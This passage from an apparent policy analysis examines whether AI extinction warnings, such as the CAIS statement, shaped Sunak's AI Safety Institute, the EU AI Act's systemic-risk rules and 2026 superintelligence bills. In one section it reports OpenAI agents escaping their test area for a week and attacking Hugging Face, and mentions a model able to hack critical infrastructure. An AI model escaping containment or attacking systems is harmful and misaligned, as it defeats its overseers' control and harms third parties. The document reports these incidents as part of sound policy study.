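The large sample and random assignment make this good evidence about individual readers. Legislatures work differently because committees have limited time, and work on superintelligence leaves less of it for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show how extinction warnings affect institutions' agendas and funding or regulators' attention. Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in the same paper, argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

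The debates in Westminster Hall and the US Senate show little sign that warnings of extinction distract legislators from present harms. Most of the MPs who spoke after Iqbal Mohamed, and Richard Blumenthal in his first exchange with Altman, moved from extinction to more familiar concerns. Legislators tend to turn to present harms, perhaps because constituents write to them about those. The objection is stronger against governments, since ministers decide how money is spent.

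*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that warnings could distract people if speakers talked only about abstract future systems and explicitly played down the harms of existing ones. Few of the legislators who cite extinction do that. Mohamed and Bernie Sanders, for example, also spoke about other harms.

### Why one warning can support three policies

The last step, from a serious risk to a particular measure, receives the least attention in speeches. Imagine three people who signed the CAIS statement. All of them believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction this century if governments do nothing. Each has also thought about how three policies would change that figure:

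| Signatory | After a national ban | After licensing | After more research funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Ben | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Clara | 5% | 5% | 2% |

Anna thinks nobody will learn to control a superintelligence in time, and that other countries would copy a ban. Ben's figure goes up under a ban because he thinks the work would move to countries with lower standards, but he thinks good inspectors could catch dangerous models at home. Clara agrees that the work would move abroad, though she doesn't expect it to become more dangerous there. She also thinks no test can yet tell a safe system from an unsafe one, so an inspector would be guessing, and that only research can fix this.

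Anna, Ben and Clara can all sincerely sign the same sentence. They agree on how large the risk is but disagree about other countries, inspectors and science, so a legislator who tells Parliament that all three fear extinction has given it no reason to choose the ban.

The figures are invented, but signatories do disagree about policy. Hinton, Bengio and Russell later called for a prohibition. Altman asked for licences and then argued against prior approval. Amodei told senators he wanted outside tests and public money for research on testing. Signatories can also support several of these policies at once, as Bengio did when he testified in 2023.

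Researchers as a whole are just as divided about the remedy. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly and 29% if it kept its current pace. The share who preferred a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. The survey long predates the incidents of 2026, and opinion may have changed since. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 researchers and found that nearly 40%, still less than a majority, favoured slowing the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

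Calls for more research have much wider support. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more work on AI safety. Of the policies discussed, Clara's is therefore the one that a legislator could most honestly say researchers support, although they have an obvious interest in research funding.

Experts who agree about a specific danger may still disagree about what to do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025. Twenty named AI that automates AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about how soon it might come and how governments should respond, and some thought certain remedies might be worse than the problem. The British and American bills to ban superintelligence both try to restrict this kind of research.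 Their sponsors can cite the interviews as evidence that researchers see a danger, but not that they agree on a ban.

Walton's question about expertise has a different answer here. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks gives him little basis for judging whether China would accept inspectors or whether a court could enforce a ban. Specialists in arms control and export rules would know more, but legislators have seldom quoted them. According to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert thought that getting countries and companies to slow down might be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

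More than 1,250 AI researchers signed a 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help create the option of slowing AI down. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this deliberately across the industry, as Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports. A legislator could cite the letter to argue for building those tools, but it is poor support for a ban that would need them immediately.

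Some measures would be useful whether Anna, Ben or Clara turned out to be right. If the law required outside tests and reports of serious incidents, Ben's inspectors would have something to act on, Clara's researchers would learn which methods fail, and Anna would have evidence to show countries reluctant to join a ban. The warnings justify these measures fairly well, because the measures cost much less than a prohibition and don't depend on a single theory of how AI might be controlled. The warnings barely justify some other proposals that legislators have attached to them, such as the bias checks Mohamed praised.

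A ban could still be the right policy. If Anna's beliefs are correct, it is by far the best of the three, and half-measures would waste the time that remains. But its supporters have to defend those beliefs with evidence about enforcement and other countries, which the CAIS statement doesn't contain. Goldsmith offered a little of this evidence when he spoke about scarce chips and huge data centres. Those remarks supported his prohibition more than the list of signatures did, because they gave peers some reason to think a government could enforce it.

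## Have the citations changed policy?

By early December 2026 neither Britain nor the United States had passed a law to prevent AI from causing human extinction. But a legislator who quotes Hinton might still lead colleagues to spend more time on AI, somebody to draft a bill, or ministers to say things they used to avoid. A campaign can achieve one of these without the others. lgonza and a co-author, who admire ControlAI's work, credit it with two Lords debates and a Commons amendment, but admit that "much remains to be seen" about whether parliamentary support will become policy.

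A citation caused one of these effects only if things would have gone differently without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the CAIS statement, so the evidence has to come from the order of events, the reasons decision-makers gave, and comparisons with places where the warnings were absent.

| Possible effect | What would show that a citation caused it |
|---|---|
| More attention | Members discuss AI more after the citation, say that it prompted them, and discuss it more than members of a similar legislature who never heard it |
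| New proposals | The sponsor starts drafting after hearing the warning, gives it as a reason, and had shown no interest before |
| A change in what governments say | Ministers adopt a claim they had avoided and credit the people cited, while governments that never faced the warning keep their old wording |
| Binding law | A provision enters the text after the citation, negotiators connect the two, and similar laws elsewhere lack it |

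All three kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The order of events can rule out a cause but can't establish one, because much else happened in the same months. Politicians tend to give the reasons that sound best. Comparing governments that heard the warning with governments that didn't would be the most convincing, but the CAIS statement made news around the world, so hardly any government missed it.

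A scientist's warning may also have changed policy without any legislator's speech contributing, for example if a prime minister read it in a newspaper.

### Sunak and the CAIS statement

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government was already funding AI when CAIS published its statement on 30 May 2023. On 24 April it had announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would pay for infrastructure and for AI in public services. Ministers hoped to raise productivity and give Britain "sovereign" capabilities of its own. They also promised safety, largely so that businesses and the public would trust the technology enough to use it.

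A month later, on 24 May, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The government had therefore used the term "existential threats" in an official text six days before the CAIS statement came out.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of this meeting, who said that Sunak asked the three men why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That sounds like the CAIS statement, but CAIS had not yet published it. Sunak may have heard about it while CAIS was collecting signatures, or the two people may have confused the meeting with a later conversation. Sunak also persuaded the three companies to let his officials test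 new models before release, so he secured the most useful part of his later policy before the public saw the statement.

When the statement appeared, Sunak shared it online. He told broadcasters that people worried by reports of an existential risk should be reassured, because the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). But he did not change his policy on regulation, which *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the next day as "keenly light touch".

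About a week later, Sunak announced an international summit. Countries, companies and researchers would agree on measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks, according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. SheCanCode's reprint of the announcement, under the same title, mentions that dozens of leading experts had issued a warning the week before.

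The summit came after the CAIS statement, and the government connected the two. But governments rarely think of a world summit and announce it within about a week, and Sunak had already raised AI with other leaders at the G7 meeting in Japan. The statement probably affected how he presented the summit more than his decision to hold it.

Sunak was still cautious about whether the risk was real. At London Tech Week that June, he told the audience that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". When somebody asked whether he believed there was an existential risk, he began with jobs and misuse, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. He then attributed the talk of existential risk to other people. Senator Blumenthal had also turned from extinction to jobs a few weeks earlier.

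Meanwhile, the taskforce changed within seven months from a project for spreading AI through public services into one for finding out whether AI was dangerous. To chair it, Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about a race to build "God-like AI". In the UK government's announcement, Hogarth linked his new job to the coming safety summit. Ministers renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, according to a written statement to the UK Parliament. In November it became the AI Safety Institute.

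In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October, Sunak (2023) explained why he was founding the institute. He read out the CAIS statement, then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never arise. But he argued that because so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". He also thought companies should not be left "marking their own homework".

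This is the clearest case of a national leader giving the warnings as his reason for a particular decision. Sunak might have founded something similar anyway, since he already had the money, the staff and the companies' agreement. But the shift towards extreme risks followed a spring of warnings, so, given his stated reason, they probably had a large influence. The CAIS statement was only part of that influence, along with the pause letter, Hogarth's article and what the chief executives told Sunak in private.

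Legislators' citations deserve very little credit for the summit. Lord Fairfax read the CAIS statement to the House of Lords on 24 July, more than six weeks after Sunak announced the summit. Michael Cohen had told a Commons committee in January about the risk of extinction, but Sunak credited developers and experts, not Parliament. The prime minister was ahead of most legislators on this subject, so they can't have persuaded him.

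The warnings did not persuade him to legislate. He told the same audience that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His uncertainty about AI was also an argument for the institute.

### Bletchley Park and the institute

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of it. Sunak had quoted a warning of extinction six days earlier, but the declaration doesn't contain the words "extinction" or "existential".

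TIME reported that nine companies agreed to let government institutes test their models before release, and that the United States, Singapore and Japan founded similar bodies. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) described the summit's achievements as limited but meaningful, and noted that there were few details about this access.

That summer, British officials had asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, to examine the models more deeply. The companies refused. Officials soon found that they could run their tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and concluded that it was better to stay on good terms with the companies. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, but TIME reported that it often published neither its results nor what the companies had done about them. The warnings had helped to create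 an expert body, but it had no power to compel anyone to act.

Hinton and Bengio continued their warnings, but the Labour government that took office in July 2024 was more interested in growth. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the government had also enlisted Anthropic to help transform public services. Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, presented AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution, according to the New Statesman (2026). Each government's policy resembled what Hassabis had told it, though he may have been telling each what it wanted to hear.

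The warnings of 2023 may have had their most lasting effect through the institute, which survived the change. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body with access to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA, a think tank. Within a week it reported that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Lord Hunt quoted the institute to ministers in January 2026, and Andy Burnham read a passage from its letter to MPs that November. If Sunak had not founded the institute, both men would have had to rely on scientists outside government.

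### The EU's rules on systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the binding law most likely to have been influenced by the warnings. It has special rules for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk, specific to the most capable models, of widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. These duties have applied since August 2025.

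They are close to what Amodei and Bengio asked the US Senate for in July 2023. But EU governments had already agreed to cover general-purpose AI in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and committees of the European Parliament approved rules for foundation models on 11 May 2023. Both decisions came before the CAIS statement, so it can't explain them. It could have influenced the separate rules for systemic risk, which were added in the final negotiations that ended in December 2023.

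The evidence that the pause letter changed policy is stronger, though the letter did not mention extinction. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the law, including Brando Benifei, responded with an open letter of their own. They distanced themselves from the pause letter's more alarmist claims, but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention and promised rules designed for foundation models. Most other cases lack this kind of evidence of legislators citing a warning while drafting a law.

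The law also repeats a ten-word phrase from the Bletchley Park declaration, which the EU had signed a month before negotiators reached their deal. Recital 110, which explains what systemic risk may include, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a concern the drafters attributed to "international approaches". A recital imposes no duties of its own, but it guides how people interpret the duties that follow. Experts alarmed Sunak, Sunak held a summit, and officials in Brussels borrowed the summit's language. A warning could reach a law indirectly in this way, though each step made it milder.

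Some evidence suggests that the citations did not have a large effect. Ursula von der Leyen read out the CAIS statement in September 2023, but it evidently did not persuade the EU's three largest member states. That November, a few weeks after signing the declaration, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European AI companies. The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules, and the final text was a compromise.

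American legislators heard the same warnings that year, some directly from the scientists, but passed nothing. One important difference is that the EU already had a bill under negotiation, so its legislators could respond to a warning by adding a few articles, while Blumenthal and Hawley had to start from an outline. Warnings seem more likely to influence a law that legislators have already decided to pass than to persuade them to pass one.

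### The attack on Hugging Face and the proposals of September 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had reportedly been outside their test area for a week before OpenAI noticed, and by then the FBI had already received a report of the incident. According to Ahmed, Reuters later revealed that another company, Modal, knew of attempts to compromise users of its platforms. Before that summer, legislators who feared a loss of control had mostly cited predictions and laboratory experiments. The attack gave them a real incident to cite, which makes it the main alternative to the warnings as an explanation for the proposals that followed.

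Legislators began acting before Jacob Coxon publicized his resignation from Anthropic, so the popular account that it set off the whole burst of activity is wrong. Members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act by 30 July. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, the same day the Stop Rogue AI Act appeared. Coxon did not post until the following week. Alex Sobel introduced his British bill on 8 September, but a detailed criminal law takes more than a day or two to draft.

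The reasons people gave in public are more informative:

| Who | What they did | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Baroness Berger, July | Called for regulation | AI companies' own warnings and the attack |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Announced a ban on superintelligence | The attack, and later the scientists' warnings |
| Kanishka Narayan, 7 September | Told MPs that human control must keep up with AI | The summer's incidents |
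| Sobel, 8 September | Introduced a ban on superintelligence | Warnings from scientists and company leaders, and the attack |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 9 September | Demanded answers from OpenAI | The attack |
| Burnham, 30 November | Proposed duties for developers | The AI Security Institute's letter |

Those who wanted to ban superintelligence cited both the warnings and the attack, while those who wanted something narrower, such as an inquiry or a duty to report incidents, relied on the attack or on official evidence. Berger told Ahmed that she "could not believe how far down" she had to scroll to find reports of the attack.

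Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger did affect what happened next. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg presented the calls from Kelly, Cruz and Luna as responses to the two researchers, though it gave the hacking cases as background. Luna's call for a special session of Congress is a sign of attention, not a policy. Of the four possible effects, attention is the one the researchers' posts most plausibly had.

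Most sponsors of the bans had wanted strict limits before either event. In March 2026, Sanders proposed his data centre moratorium and Sobel proposed his kill switch. The attack probably affected when they acted and who listened more than what they believed. Without the attack, however, Hawley would have had nothing to investigate in his inquiry into OpenAI.

A rough comparison suggests that the attack mattered more to the British government than the warnings did. In January 2026 peers cited scientists, chief executives and the head of MI5 in two debates, and ministers repeated their usual position. After the attack, ministers tabled an amendment on cyber incidents involving AI, and Burnham proposed duties for developers. But Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister between the debates and these proposals, and had given his AI minister a seat in cabinet, so the new leadership may explain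 some of the change. The warnings also had some effect, because people who had spent three years hearing that AI might escape human control were readier to see the attack as more than an ordinary hack.

The government's reply to Sobel's bill fits this explanation. Figueiredo reported that ministers rejected the ban but were open to targeted measures against national security risks. Such measures can address problems like an attack on a company, but not extinction by a superintelligence that nobody has built.

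Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the timing. ControlAI's poll had found strong support for a British AI regulator by May 2025, and no law followed. Support that was already high can't by itself explain why so much happened in one month. A sudden rise in attention might explain it, and Coxon's post spread widely just as members of Congress were preparing for elections.

Competition with China mostly worked against restrictions. It helps explain why so many American proposals were for tests or voluntary guidelines, which wouldn't slow American companies much. It also gave Senator Van Hollen a reason to seek talks with Beijing. In 2023, a wish to compete was part of the case for Britain's taskforce.

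Company leaders called for a slowdown too late to have prompted the first proposals. Amodei did so on 12 September, after Sobel had introduced his bill and Sanders had announced his own. Amodei's call may have helped Sanders when he introduced his bill on 23 September, because opponents could no longer say that the whole industry wanted to go faster.

### What studies of legislatures have found

The largest study covers almost every country discussed here. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) is about AI and work rather than extinction. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched them for AI-related words in many languages, which produced 19,411 speeches, then used a language model to pick out those about work. On 538 speeches that a researcher had also coded by hand, the model's judgments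 of relevance matched the researcher's 97.8% of the time.

Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of AI speeches connected with work grew from 18.0% to 33.8%. These figures imply that speeches about work account for about 60% of the rise. Other topics, including deepfakes, weapons, copyright and extinction, account for the remaining 40%, although a speech about both jobs and extinction would count as one about work.

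Legislators were therefore talking more about AI, but the increase is poor evidence that extinction warnings caused it. Chueri and Törnberg also covered only full sittings of lower houses or single chambers, leaving out the House of Lords, the US Senate and the Canadian committees, where many of the warnings appeared. Their data end three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Of the responses speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2% favoured investment and wider use, and 21.8% favoured regulation or restriction. Members of governing parties were more likely than opposition members to describe AI as an opportunity. This may help explain why British ministers kept returning to AI's benefits even after peers read out warnings.

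A smaller but more relevant study, Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), examined all six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped statements by theme and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that America had to lead. In her view, the belief that AI is inevitable led Blumenthal to dismiss a pause even though he knew experts had called for one.

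Leach's reading explains how senators could hear a warning of extinction and reject the remedy that some of the scientists had proposed. But she goes too far in saying that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. Altman asked the senators for a licensing agency, and Blumenthal published a plan for one that September. Her method can show which ideas were common in the hearings, but not what senators would have done without the scientists' testimony.

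Interest in AI was also growing well before 2023. Stanford University's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of AI and machine learning in official proceedings. In 2020, mentions rose in the US Congress and the British Parliament but fell in the Canadian Parliament. Any later increase has to be compared with that trend.

Sweden is the closest example of a country where the warnings were faint. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) analysed opinion pieces in the Swedish public debate and found that writers emphasised short-term risks more after ChatGPT's release, while long-term risk got little attention. Academics led the discussion, not politicians. Debate about AI's dangers can therefore grow without much talk of extinction, which suggests that ChatGPT alone would have brought AI to many legislators' attention. But the study did not cover speeches in the Swedish parliament.

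No published study appears to count how often legislators mention extinction in connection with AI each year. Searching Hansard or the Congressional Record for "extinction" and "AI" would pick up debates in which one speaker discussed endangered species and another discussed chatbots, and would miss speakers who said "existential risk" or "the end of humanity" instead. Even an accurate count would include members who cited the warnings to dismiss them.

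None of these studies isolates the effect of expert warnings on legislators. A campaign group that can't brief every member at once could test this by choosing at random whom to approach first, then comparing what the two groups said and proposed over the following months. ControlAI could have done this, since it spread its British briefings over more than a year. Without random selection, nobody can tell how many of the people it briefed would have spoken up anyway.

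### Polarisation and delay

The warnings may also have made some policies harder to pass. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) anticipated that the subject might become politicised, as climate change had, with people's views of the danger following their party. That would make public discussion worse, since voters could reject evidence just because the other side cited it.

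By the autumn of 2026 there were signs that the issue was becoming partisan in America. The bills to halt development came from the left, and President Trump called talk of catastrophic risk a hoax. But Hawley, Luna and Bannon, all on the right, took the danger seriously, so the parties had not divided neatly. They could still divide over whether to restrict AI or invest in it. On AI and work, Chueri and Törnberg found that the radical left favoured restriction, while conservatives, liberals and the radical right favoured investment. If Sanders becomes the best-known advocate of preventing extinction, legislators elsewhere may come to treat the risk as another left-wing argument for restraining technology companies.

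It is harder to show that the warnings delayed regulation. When Sunak spoke in October 2023, experts told Computer Weekly (*Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*) that he was still paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms that AI was already causing. His government set up an institute instead of passing a law, and later ministers answered requests for regulation by describing the institute's work. In that sense, the response to the extinction warnings gave governments an alternative to passing any AI law. But Sunak had favoured light regulation since March 2023, before most of the warnings, so he might well have passed no law even without them.

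Critics also blame the warnings for AI hype and for large companies' influence over policy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that the companies' prominence probably comes from the money and power they already had. Leach's hearings partly support this, since industry witnesses gained much of their influence by promising cures for disease and help with the climate.

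The EU put its rules on systemic risk in the same law as its rules on biased hiring software and other everyday uses of AI. Von der Leyen cited the extinction warning when she urged negotiators to finish the whole law sooner. In Britain, Sobel introduced his ban on superintelligence on 8 September 2026. Six days later, he presented the human rights committee's proposals on a much wider range of harms.
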